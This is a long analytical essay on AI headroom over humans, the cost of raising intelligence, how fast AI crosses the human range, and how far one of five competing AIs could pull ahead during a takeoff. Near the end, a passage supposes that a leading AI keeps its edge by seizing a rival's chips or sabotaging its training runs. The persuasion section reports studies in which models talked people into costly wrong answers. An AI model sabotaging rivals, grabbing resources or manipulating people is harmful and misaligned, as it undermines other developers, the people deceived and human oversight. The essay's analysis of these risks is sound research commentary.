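*Headroom* is how far anyone, or anything, could outdo the best humans at a task. It varies a great deal between tasks. Grace says tic-tac-toe and fork design have very little, because people already play tic-tac-toe perfectly and forks are already about as good as they can be. Weather forecasting may also have little, because small disturbances grow until nobody can predict the result. She expects more headroom in tasks limited by thinking time, or where humans rely on clumsy methods, as they do in mental arithmetic.

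In a contest, being more intelligent than humans may matter less if the opponent is too. An AI lawyer might beat every human lawyer, but if both sides hire one, the courts could go on much as before. Similarly, in the five-AI case, a leader that could easily outwit people would still face four opponents that could do the same.

### Mathematics

Five years ago, AIs struggled with grade-school word problems. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems in mathematics. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counted 63% of the problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. Only 21% of the results were counterexamples, so most required more than searching for an exception. The paper very roughly estimates the average computing cost of each result at $100 to $1,000.

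The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, was not fully solved in that release. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it in November with the company's AI, Claude. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, a post by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, Alpöge says he chose the general approach before Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

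djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, looked at the 100 most-discussed open problems and counted 32 that had been resolved in the previous six months. That was more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, and the earlier record for a single year was four. On this list, then, AI really did produce decades of results in half a year. Mathematics clearly had a lot of headroom.

It's harder to say how much more intelligent this makes the AIs. Grace pointed out in 2022 that if several people can solve level 9 problems and nobody can solve level 10 problems, the first AI to reach level 10 surpasses all of humanity while being only slightly better than the best human. OpenAI also posed about 4,000 problems to get its 372 solutions, a rate of roughly 9%. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026), the company didn't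 release data on the problems its AI couldn't solve, which would have shown more about the AI's limits.

One proof concerns how much room is left for improvement, even for a superintelligence. The main calculation in training and running AI is multiplying two large tables of numbers, or matrices. For tables with n rows and n columns, the best method before October took about n^2.37 steps. OpenAI found one that takes about n^2.25. For tables with a million rows, and ignoring overhead, that is about a fifth as many steps. In November the company released a proof that no method can have a lower exponent when the steps counted are arithmetic operations, as Andreas Maier (2026) reported in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. A superintelligence could still find a method with the same exponent and less overhead. Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* notes that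 the overhead is so large that nobody has yet found a case where the new method is faster in practice.

That raises the question of whether mathematical ability brings power. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) wrote that he knew of no direct practical uses for any of the October results. He was sure that some would come once people understood the ideas, but that could take years. Yudkowsky has a more immediate worry, because he thinks the methods behind the Riemann proof should work on anything with a definite test, including making AI better at making AI. He compares the proof to a company's announcement that it has a million tons of partly enriched uranium.

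If Yudkowsky is right about what a large jump in AI intelligence requires, several companies have it. *מאות שנות מחקר, שבוע של תגליות*, a report in the Israeli newspaper Globes, says Anthropic and OpenAI presented proofs of the same 1979 conjecture about efficient computation one day apart. According to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*, OpenAI says it tried its AI on the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous problems with a million-dollar prize for each, only after hearing that Anthropic had solved at least one. Announcement dates are a poor guide to when a company first had a result, and knowing that a rival has solved a problem helps a company solve it too. Still, the AIs gained a huge lead over human mathematicians without any one company getting far ahead of the others.

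### Forecasting

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans, especially teams using simple tools, at forecasting geopolitical events. They thought most of the remaining error came from chance, so greater intelligence couldn't remove it.

The Brier score, which forecasters often use, shows why this is plausible. It is the square of the difference between the forecast and what happened (1 if the event occurs and 0 if it doesn't), so lower is better. If an event has a 70% chance, someone who forecasts 70% will score 0.21 on average, and someone who forecasts 60% will score 0.22. Perfect judgment improves the score by only 0.01, and the remaining 0.21 is due to luck. Better information could still help by revealing that the chance was really 95%.

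*Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, uses scores from the forecasting site Metaculus. Answering 50% to every question scores 0.25, and the site's professional forecasters score about 0.12. A perfect forecaster would score 0, so it could improve on the professionals only by about as much as they improve on guessing. The essay concludes that people shouldn't expect miracles but ordinary-sized gains are still possible.

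AIs have quickly caught up with professional forecasters. Metaculus compares a team of ten professionals with a team of the ten best bots. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that the bots trailed by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, by 1.25 in spring 2026 and by 0.26 in summer 2026. The last difference is far too small to distinguish from luck. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

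The bots did better in a separate contest, the Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and machines. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that a bot was in first place on 20 August, and AFP reported that AIs finished first and second in September. No AI had won before. De Neufville, a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, had written a year earlier that AIs couldn't compete with the best humans, but he now thinks they are close.

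The Forecasting Research Institute found in July that AIs had probably matched skilled humans on its forecasting benchmark. Good Judgment, a company that employs human forecasters, objected in *Not So Fast* that many of the questions were about things like football goals and temperature records, for which there is plenty of data. Such questions may suit machines unusually well, and a new kind of political crisis would be a harder test.

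*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, says their predictions about forecasting and persuasion have already been falsified or soon will be. For forecasting, "soon will be" is fairer, because they predicted that AI wouldn't do meaningfully better than trained humans, and the current tie between bots and professionals is consistent with that. If the two are still tied in two years, Narayanan and Kapoor will look right about how little room there is to improve on trained humans, but one season of slow improvement is too little evidence to judge by.

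The Metaculus results also suggest that a larger team isn't necessarily better. A team of all 274 bots did much worse than the team of ten and trailed the professionals by about 12 points, presumably because the weaker bots lowered its score.

A small edge can still be worth a lot. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Scott Alexander (2026) describes meeting a startup founder who said his AI had turned $35 into $2 million on a prediction market in seven months. This isn't strong evidence, because founders whose AIs lost everything are less likely to talk about it. But an AI that gained 1% on each bet, and reinvested it all, would need only about 1,100 bets to do the same. It would also need people on the other side who kept losing, so most of the profit would disappear once rivals had equally good forecasters.

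### Persuasion and research judgment

Narayanan and Kapoor made the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests. Schoenegger and colleagues (2025) tested a mild version of this in an experiment where people took a quiz for money while either a paid human or a language model tried to talk them into particular answers. The model was more persuasive, including when it argued for wrong answers that cost them money. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with language models, and found that the methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

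These results count against the prediction, but a lost quiz bonus is a small loss. Nobody has shown that an AI could talk a careful official into handing over a data center. The official could also ask another AI whether the argument was any good, so persuasion may be one of the contests where rivals cancel out much of the leader's advantage.

AIs look weakest at judging which research is worth doing. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton had models choose the better of two AI safety proposals in 92 pairs that experts had already judged. The best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for humans. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November, two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it.

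This weakness might slow down self-improvement, since an AI that can't tell good ideas from bad ones will waste a lot of computing power on the bad ones. It also fits Yudkowsky's remark about definite tests. A computer can check a proof in hours, but it may take years to find out whether a research proposal was good.

With only 92 pairs, though, a model's score could easily be off by five points or more. And because the test measures agreement with experts, a model with better judgment than theirs would lose points whenever it correctly disagreed with them. It would be fairer to carry out both proposals in each pair and see which one worked.

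## What the cost of building low intelligence shows about a gap

Another argument for a large gap between AI and human intelligence is based on the resources needed to build a mind. It has an evolutionary version and a commercial one.

In the evolutionary form of the argument, nearly all of the work goes into building low intelligence. Animals have had brains for more than 500 million years, but the ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated only about six million years ago. Evolution therefore spent about 99% of that time getting to something like an ape, and about 1% getting from there to people. If AI follows the same pattern, a company with an AI as clever as a chimpanzee will have done almost all the work needed to reach human genius, and going beyond that will take little more.

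The commercial form concerns what developers will do once they have a weak AI. Suppose an AI about as useful as a mediocre office worker costs $1 billion to develop, and one better than any human costs $1.05 billion. A developer would spend the extra $50 million rather than stop at the weaker one. *Making or breaking a thinking machine* (Grace 2015) describes, and then criticizes, a similar expectation that AI won't spend years being "employable but cognitively limited".

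The evolutionary form of the argument requires total cost to rise steeply with ability up to the level of apes, then barely rise until well past the best human. The commercial form, as usually stated, requires only that a strong AI cost little more in total than a weak one. Even that is more than it needs, because a company that has already paid for a weak AI only has to decide whether the next improvement will earn more than it costs.

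The record so far supports the commercial form much better than the evolutionary one. Developers have gone beyond weak AI, but they have had to spend heavily to do it.

### Two curves with the same beginning

In this invented example, one step is the distance from an average human to the best human, and it costs 1.

| Ability | Total cost if later steps get cheaper | Total cost if later steps get dearer |
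|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee | 90 | 90 |
| Average human | 99 | 99 |
| Best human | 100 | 100 |
| One step above | 100.5 | 110 |
| Two steps above | 100.75 | 210 |
| Three steps above | 100.875 | 1,210 |

In the middle column, each step above the best human costs half as much as the one before, so the total never reaches 101. In the right-hand column, each step costs ten times as much as the one before. The costs up to human level are the same in both columns, so we can't tell from them which column is right.

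Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, answers that nobody knows of any reason for the difficulty to rise sharply just after human level. That's a fair reply to someone who claims it rises at exactly that point. But the difficulty could start rising at any level, and there is a reason to expect a sharp rise near human level for language models, because they learn mostly from human writing, none of which was written by anything smarter than a human.

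To infer from evolution that superintelligence would be easy to build, one has to show that the difficulty of increasing intelligence follows a similar pattern for engineers and evolution, and that selection for intelligence didn't become far stronger in the last few million years. One also has to show that getting from the level of the least able humans to that of the most able is easy, and that progress stays easy above that level, where evolution provides no data.

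### Evolution as a guide to engineering

Yudkowsky compares human intelligence to the icing on a cake of chimpanzee intelligence. Humans and chimpanzees share most of their brain structures. He would be astonished if engineers who had taken eighty years to build an AI equivalent to *Homo erectus*, an early human species, needed another ninety to reach modern humans.

Yudkowsky also argues that engineers should find every stage easier than evolution did, because they can plan. Evolution has almost never produced a freely rotating wheel, since it can't work toward one through useless half-wheels. But this argument only limits how hard each stage could be for engineers. Difficulty could still rise from stage to stage in a different pattern than it did for evolution. Yudkowsky accepts that this is possible but thinks it unlikely. If it happened, he says, he would conclude that someone had matched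 *Homo erectus* on most problems without building anything like one.

Language models are close to that case, because companies built them without first paying to develop animal-level intelligence. No company built an artificial chimpanzee first, and models were writing passable essays while robots still struggled to fold laundry.

Selection for intelligence probably became stronger. Yudkowsky notes that the better brain is much more likely to decide a contest between two humans than one between two scorpions. If the pressure on brains had been a thousand times as strong since *Homo erectus*, those 1.8 million years would have been worth 1.8 billion years at the earlier strength, and the step from *Homo erectus* to modern humans would have taken a lot of selection.

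He doubts that extra pressure could achieve so much. A mutation that helps only in combination with another can't spread until the other is common, so some changes have to come one after another. Human brains also look like scaled-up chimpanzee brains, with few new parts.

He also has a mathematical argument. A mutation that gives its carriers a reproductive advantage of *s* has about a 2*s* chance of spreading through the whole population. In a population of *N*, that takes about 2 ln(*N*)/*s* generations. With an advantage of 3% and a population of 500,000, the chance is 6% and the spread takes 875 generations, or about 17,500 years if a generation is twenty years. With an advantage of 0.1%, the chance is 0.2% and the spread takes more than half a million years. If the benefits of each improvement had shrunk that far, intelligence would hardly have risen.

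This is a good argument that better brains kept leading to more surviving children. It's a weaker argument about ability, because a small gain in ability can lead to many more surviving children, for instance if everyone prefers the cleverest available mate. Yudkowsky mentions this exception himself.

Luck could also distort the record, because on planets where intelligence never evolved, there is nobody to notice. Yudkowsky imagines lockpickers with five hours to open five locks, each of which normally takes ten hours or a hundred. The few who succeed will, on average, have spent about as long on the hardest lock as on each of the others. By the same reasoning, a step so improbable that it never happens on most planets should have taken up a large part of Earth's history. Humans evolved from apes in only a few million years, so that step probably wasn't a fluke.

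Christiano has a different objection, which *Continuing the takeoffs debate* quotes at length. Natural selection wasn't favoring chimpanzees that were good at science, technology or passing on knowledge. Some simple change might therefore have made them much better at all three, and humans may be the result of such a change. But AI developers are always trying to make their systems more useful, so they are less likely to miss a large, easy improvement for millions of years. If Christiano is right, the jump from apes to humans happened because evolution hadn't been selecting for these abilities, and it is weak evidence about how hard it is for engineers to raise intelligence.

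The essay only partly supports this argument. It gives a 50% chance that simple changes would have made chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture, and only a 30% chance that developers will keep finding every simple, powerful change to AI. They missed one before, when most of the field gave up on neural networks after a critical book in 1969. Some gains may also be abrupt no matter who is looking for them. For example, if each person copies a skill correctly 90% of the time, it survives about ten copyings on average, but raising that rate to 95% doubles the number to about twenty.

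*Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* makes a related point. In most species, nearly everything an animal learns is lost when it dies, and only small genetic changes carry over to the next generation. Humans escaped this by teaching one another. AI developers never had the problem, because they can save a trained model and reuse the text it learned from. So AI has already had at least part of the gain that made humans take off so quickly.

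### How wide the human range is

In *My Childhood Role Model*, Yudkowsky places a mouse, a chimpanzee, a "village idiot" and Einstein on a scale of intelligence. The two humans are almost touching, and the scale continues far to their right. He reasons that the two humans' brains have all the same parts, so the difference in intelligence must be minor. When the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw the picture in 2006, he said Einstein should be far to the right.

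Grace thinks the inference from similar brains is wrong. She imagines someone with a yard full of rocket cars, all of the same design. Some go hundreds of miles an hour and others barely crawl. The owner is building his own car and concludes that soon after it can crawl, it will be fast. But a slow rocket car may just have a broken fuel tank, which takes an afternoon to fix because nearly all the work of designing a fast car has already been done. Engineers took far longer to get from the first crawling car to a fast one.

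People could differ in intelligence for the same reason. Harmful mutations appear in every generation and selection removes them only gradually, so some people will always have brains that work less well than the common design allows, however hard that design is to improve. Grace adds that a dead person's brain closely resembles a living one, yet AI passed the level of a dead human long ago and did not then quickly surpass living people.

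One of her readers asked whether a computer might quickly become a better version of its own design. Grace replied that it would be strange for developers to have a good design and only broken examples of it. But something similar happened in 2022, when Google researchers raised a language model's score on grade-school math problems from 18% to 57% just by showing it examples worked out step by step. The model already had the ability. But everyone soon knew the method, and later models had to improve in more expensive ways.

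Some direct measurements suggest that the range of human ability is wide, and others that it is narrow. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* cites a 1957 finding that the top researchers in a laboratory were often at least ten times as productive as the least productive. In one year of the Putnam mathematics competition, a third of the entrants scored zero and someone scored 100. *How broad is the human cognitive spectrum* similarly argues that on many tasks, the typical practitioner is much closer to a complete beginner than to the best. But a commenter on that essay pointed to a 1935 study of many human abilities, including running, in which the best of a thousand people was often only two or three times as good as the worst.

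None of this shows how much effort it would take to cross the range. Building a programmer ten times as productive as another might take 1% more effort, or a thousand times as much.

### Alexander changes his mind

Scott Alexander once found Yudkowsky's picture very convincing, and cited how quickly Go programs went from never winning an even game against a professional to beating the champion Lee Sedol. Then he looked at Grace's figures for chess, where programs took about fifty years to get from the level of the worst human players to that of the best. In his Slate Star Codex post *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*, he tries to explain how both the picture and the figures could be right.

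He likes Grace's explanation about mutations but thinks it leaves too much out. Damage from mutations explains why people differ in intelligence, but a mouse still seems much further from an average person than an average person is from Einstein.

Perhaps, he suggests, people use very little of their brains when they play chess. He imagines a girl whose parents have locked her powerful computer so that it only runs the game Minecraft. She needs a calculator, so she builds a terribly slow one out of Minecraft blocks. Bad chess players might be in her position, while good ones have found a way to use more of the machine. But brains should be well suited to driving, and in 2017 self-driving cars seemed stuck somewhere between the worst human drivers and the best. (Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, now reports far fewer injury crashes than human drivers have.)

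An AI might also be superhuman at some parts of a task and very bad at others, so that it only looks human on average. Alexander found it suspicious that the average landed in the human range so often. One of his readers had a good answer, which was that people only hold contests between humans and computers where both have a chance.

Alexander's last explanation is that Hofstadter was right and the range of human intelligence is enormous. If a mouse scores 10, a chimpanzee 20, an average person 100 and Einstein 200, most of the distance to Einstein lies within the human range. An AI that took five years to reach the chimpanzee's level would need another 45 years at the same pace to reach Einstein's.

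This explanation undermines the idea of a narrow range, but it strengthens the evolutionary argument. If people are that far above chimpanzees and evolution took only a few million years to get there, intelligence must be easy to increase once the basic design exists. Alexander compares intelligence to the hydrogen bomb, which was very hard to invent but easy to make bigger by adding more hydrogen. He notes that this doesn't match progress in AI, where every improvement had taken a lot of work.

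### How long AI took to cross the range

Chess programs took 49 years to cross the range of human skill, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020). A program first played about as well as a human beginner in 1957, and the best program's rating passed the highest human rating in 2006. Grace's *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020) found that Go took more than thirty years, ending in 2017. Checkers took about 38 years, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts*, though the early records are unreliable. For the computer game StarCraft, Korzekwa (2020) estimated that programs took about twenty years to go from the level of a beginner to that of a strong professional.

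Progress on medical images was also slow. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy* reports that computers started just below expert level at detecting an eye disease caused by diabetes, and took about ten years to reach that level.

ImageNet, a test of recognizing what is in a photograph, fits Yudkowsky's view much better. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020), programs took at least fourteen years to match an untrained person and only three more, from 2012 to 2015, to match a trained one. The untrained level was measured on five people, all staff or their friends, and the trained level on a single expert.

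The best chess program's rating rose by about 43 points a year from 1957 to 2006, and by about 47 a year from then until 2020. The pace barely changed after programs passed the best human, which is evidence against a sudden speed-up or slowdown at that level. But computers became far faster over those decades, so steady progress in chess doesn't mean that each step took the same amount of computation.

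These figures all describe how long a whole field took, but a single program can cross the human range much faster. *Altruists Should Prioritize Artificial Intelligence* notes that AlphaZero started with only the rules and became superhuman at Go, chess and shogi in under 24 hours each. That came after researchers had spent decades working out how to build such a program.

Language models have crossed parts of the range faster than the game programs did. In 2021 they struggled with grade-school word problems. In July 2025 two of them reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a standard that dozens of teenagers meet every year. According to Mowshowitz, Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis sixteen months later.

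Yudkowsky conceded in 2025 that he had underestimated how long AI would take to get from seeming like a village idiot to seeming like Einstein, but added that the time so far was less than 7% of AI's 75-year history, or about five years. He may have conceded too much about mathematics. In other areas, models are still between those two levels. Forecasting bots have only just matched professionals, and models are poor at choosing between research proposals. Even in mathematics, five years was long enough for several companies to cross that range together.

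The crossing may take years only because of how language models work. The enormous amount of text they read may make up for weaker reasoning and much slower learning. An AI that learned as efficiently as a human might cross the range faster, as Byrnes expects, but nobody has built one yet, so there is no record to check.

### What each step costs now

More capable language models have taken far more computation to train. OpenAI researchers found in 2020 that multiplying a model's training computation by ten lowered its prediction error by only about a tenth. The research group Epoch AI estimates that GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ calculations to train in 2020, GPT-4 about 2 × 10²⁵ in 2022, and xAI's Grok 4 about 5 × 10²⁶ in 2025. Training computation therefore grew about 1,600 times in five years, whereas a human brain is only about four times the size of a chimpanzee's.

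Prediction error can understate improvement, though, because a model can become far more useful when its error falls by only a tenth. OpenAI said that GPT-3.5 scored near the bottom tenth of human test-takers on a simulated bar exam and GPT-4 near the top tenth. A later analysis ranked GPT-4 well below the top tenth but still found a big improvement.

Better methods also make any given level of intelligence cheaper to build over time. Epoch's researchers estimated in 2024 that the computation needed for a fixed level of language ability had halved about every eight months. At that rate, a company that reaches the same level two years after the first has to pay for only an eighth as much computation.

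High costs haven't stopped developers from building stronger models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that GPT-4 cost more than $100 million to train, and OpenAI paid this even though it already had weaker models to sell. If a weak AI costs 100 and earns 120, and a strong one costs another 1,000 and earns 3,000, it makes sense to build the strong one. So the commercial form of the argument doesn't require the next step to be cheap. It would fail only if that step cost more than investors expected to get back.

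### What the curve does to a lead

The two columns in the invented example have very different consequences for the five AIs. If later steps get cheaper, a leader that has spent 100.875 is three steps above the best human, while a rival that has spent 100 is level with that human. The leader has gained a huge lead by spending less than 1% more, and the rival could close it by spending the same extra amount, if the leader gave it time.

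If later steps are more expensive, that extra 0.875 buys almost nothing. The leader then has to spend 210 to be one step ahead of a rival that has spent 110. Companies with similar budgets would therefore have AIs of similar intelligence, which helps the coalition.

Yudkowsky applies similar reasoning to evolution. He argues that if extra intelligence had become much harder to evolve, other species should have nearly caught up with humans, just as many species are poisonous and none has far better poison than the rest. He takes the lack of competitors as evidence that it didn't become harder. But humans did have close competitors until about 40,000 years ago, including Neanderthals, whose brains were at least as big as ours.

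The evidence from language models looks more like the right-hand column, at least for whoever reaches each level first. Costs like these should keep the five AIs close together unless one company can outspend the others many times over. A company with 1,210 to spend would be two steps ahead of a rival with 121, and the rival couldn't catch up until better methods lowered the price. The rivals would be even worse off if the leader found a method with costs like those in the middle column and kept it secret while they were still paying the costs in the right-hand column.

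## How far ahead of its rivals one AI could get

A secret method gives its owner a lead, but rivals will probably find the same method, or one as good, weeks or months later. The faster AIs are improving, the more capable the leader will be than its rivals in the meantime.

### Turning months into ability

Suppose ability doubles every *d* months and a rival follows the leader's path *L* months behind. The leader has had L/d more doublings, so it is 2^(L/d) times as capable as the rival.

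METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, publishes the best-known estimates of a doubling time. It times skilled professionals on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to AIs. An AI's *time horizon* is the length of task it completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled professional. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that time horizons now double about every 3.6 months. The other two doubling times in this table are only for comparison.

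| Ability doubles every | One-month lead | Six-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.06 times | 1.4 times |
| 3.6 months | 1.2 times | 3.2 times |
| Half a month | 4 times | 4,096 times |

At the rate of progress METR has measured, a one-month lead gives an AI little advantage. If capability doubled every half month, the same lead would make it four times as capable as its rivals.

A time horizon 3.2 times as long doesn't make an AI 3.2 times as powerful, though. As METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the time horizon measures how hard a task the AI can do, and solving a thousand one-hour problems still counts as a one-hour task. An AI with a 27-hour horizon might design something that one with an eight-hour horizon never could, or it might do the same jobs slightly more reliably. Power also depends on chips, money and allies, which METR's tasks don't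 measure.

Time horizons also average over an AI's strengths and weaknesses. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A rival with a shorter horizon could therefore beat the leader at some kinds of work.

The measurements are also noisy. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) describes a model whose horizon could plausibly have been anywhere from 5 to 66 hours. At one doubling every 3.6 months, that range covers more than a year of progress, so it could easily hide a six-month lead. METR has since added harder tasks, on which the best public models reach up to 27 hours.

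### When each doubling comes sooner than the last

The formula above assumes that every doubling takes equally long. If AIs do more and more of the work of improving AI, each doubling might come sooner than the one before. A simple equation for this is

C = 1/(k(T − t))

where C is ability, t is the time, k is a constant that sets the units, and T is the date at which the equation gives infinite ability. Ability doubles whenever the time left until T halves, so each doubling takes half as long as the last.

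A rival L months behind has the ability that the leader had L months ago, when the time left was T − t + L. Dividing the leader's ability by the rival's gives

1 + L/(T − t)

A year before T, a leader that stays one month ahead of its rival is only about 1.1 times as capable. It is twice as capable one month before T, 11 times as capable three days before, and 241 times as capable three hours before.

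No real AI could follow this curve all the way to T. Three hours before T, the next doubling would have to take 90 minutes, and the one after that 45. But an AI has to run experiments to find out whether a change helped. A given stock of chips can do only so many calculations in that time, so growth has to level off at some point.

Suppose each AI stops improving at a hundred times the ability that the leader had one month before T. The leader reaches this limit about seven hours before T, when it is about a hundred times as capable as its rival. The rival keeps improving and catches up a month later, when it reaches the same limit. The leader is still about fifty times as capable halfway through that month, and 11 times as capable three days before the rival catches up.

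So even a very steep takeoff might give the leader only a month of overwhelming superiority. Bostrom's comparison between the length of a takeoff and the usual lag explains how the leader gets that month, but not what it could do with it. The leader would keep its lead only if it used the month to stop the rival from catching up, perhaps by taking the rival's chips or sabotaging its training runs.

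### How much AI is speeding up AI research

Progress doesn't yet look like it follows that equation. For models released between 2019 and March 2025, METR found that steady doubling fit the data much better than a curve that reaches infinity on a fixed date. METR then estimated a doubling time of about seven months, roughly twice the current one. Progress has clearly sped up, but one change of pace is weak evidence that it will keep speeding up.

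METR staff also spent eleven weeks working at Anthropic between August and October 2026 to study acceleration inside a single company, using internal data and about fifteen interviews. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks.

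That estimate is very uncertain. METR said the true figure could be closer to 1.3 or 3. Its main evidence was an index of benchmark scores that had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Other ways of analyzing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration.

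Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists METR's reasons the number might be wrong. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, where AI may be improving unusually fast, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. But progress could accelerate further as AI takes over more of the research. Epoch AI likewise found acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers.

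Anthropic's own staff gave much higher figures. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, those using the best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, but this number and the lower one could both be roughly right. If AI did 55% of the research work 12 times as fast and left the rest unchanged, research overall would go about twice as fast. Even if AI did that 55% instantly, research would go only 2.2 times as fast unless AI also sped up the other 45%.

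AI agents are starting to do some of the work of AI research. In *Research acceleration*, OpenAI estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing code for the systems that run finished models, so people still do much of the work.

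In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses OpenAI's figures to argue that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI can do in practice. He seems right about this, since agents that fail at more than half of two-to-four-hour research tasks are far from the 27 hours that METR measured on tidier tasks. He has thinner evidence for his claim that real-world ability is growing much more slowly than forecasters expected. He relies mostly on the months from June to October, but success on the longer tasks nearly tripled in seven months.

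Estimates of how much fully automating AI research would speed up progress vary widely. In 2025, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of the research group Forethought estimated that if AI did all AI research, there would be about a 60% chance that better software would bring more than three years of AI progress in less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would bring more than ten.

Their answer depends heavily on how many times software doubles in efficiency when the total research effort spent on it doubles. If AIs do all the research on a fixed number of chips, progress accelerates when this number is above 1 and slows down when it is below 1. Their central estimate was 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. At 1.2, each doubling in efficiency takes about 11% less time than the last, compared with 50% less in the equation above. At 0.8, each doubling takes about 19% longer than the last.

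### Whether a shortage of chips would stop it

AI researchers need chips to test their ideas. If a company had a hundred times as many researchers but the same number of chips, each researcher would get a hundredth of the computing power. Better researchers could make up for some of this by choosing more informative experiments, but nobody knows how much.

In 2025, the economists Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used data on what four AI companies had spent on researchers and computing to study whether a shortage of chips would stop a software-driven takeoff. In one version of their analysis, researchers could easily replace computing power, so a shortage wouldn't stop it. The other version assumed that useful experiments have to get bigger as the best models do. In that version, researchers could hardly replace computing power at all, and a shortage would stop the takeoff. With data on so few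 companies, Whitfill and Wu couldn't tell which assumption was right.

METR's findings at Anthropic count somewhat against an early limit. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation hadn't caused the acceleration. It also saw no major shortage of computing power, data or new ideas that would hold the company back over the next 12 months. But METR had changed its mind about this several times during the study and wasn't confident in its answer. Anthropic's training runs were also still growing, so the findings don't show what would happen if a company could use only the chips it already had.

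A limit on chips would affect the five AIs differently. If research speed depends mostly on computing power, the company with the most chips would pull ahead, and a secret idea would matter less. If software can improve quickly on the same chips, a smaller company could take the lead, and outsiders would find that harder to foresee.

### What shrinks a lead

Published ideas are the most obvious way for rivals to catch up. Researchers at Google described the transformer in 2017, and OpenAI built its GPT models on it. Even without a paper, rivals learn something when they see that an approach works. OpenAI released a preview of its first "reasoning" model, o1, in September 2024 but didn't disclose how it had trained the model. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, and published its method.

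Employees take knowledge with them when they move to a rival. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic. In 2025 Meta hired several researchers from OpenAI, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said Meta had offered some of his staff bonuses of $100 million. An engineer who leaves can't legally take any files, but she remembers which experiments failed, and that alone could save her new employer months.

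In January 2026 an American jury convicted a former Google engineer of stealing documents about the company's AI chips and data centers. A thief who copied the leading model's weights, the numbers that make up the finished model, would catch up at once if they had enough chips to run it. But the weights don't include the knowledge needed to build the next model, so the thief could fall behind again.

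Rivals can also train a model on a better model's answers, a technique called distillation. Anthropic said in February 2026 that three Chinese companies had held more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fake accounts. The new model usually ends up somewhat worse than the better one, so distillation helps a rival catch up but not take the lead.

Shared suppliers also make it harder for one AI to get far ahead. TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips, including those that Nvidia and Google design, and when it improves its manufacturing process, all its customers benefit. Google sells computing power to Anthropic, its competitor. A supplier does better with several customers than with one, so it has a reason to keep the companies that are behind in business.

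### What widens a lead

A developer can stop most of this copying by keeping its best model to itself. Outsiders can't distill a model they can't use, and they can't tell which approach worked if they don't know that one did. The developer gives up sales, as Hanson pointed out, but it may think faster research is worth more.

Automated research makes that choice more attractive, because a model that speeds up research by half is much more valuable to an AI company than to most customers. Automation also means fewer people know how the research works. If an AI finds an improvement and its copies put the improvement to use, fewer employees can take the idea to a competitor.

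Money then matters more, because a company that can't afford to use as much AI as its rivals falls behind in research even if it has access to the same model. At OpenAI, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October at list prices, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000. The heaviest users' spending was also growing faster. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), demand for running AI models also seems to be growing much faster than the computing power available for it, so a company that has fallen behind may not be able to buy enough to catch up quickly.

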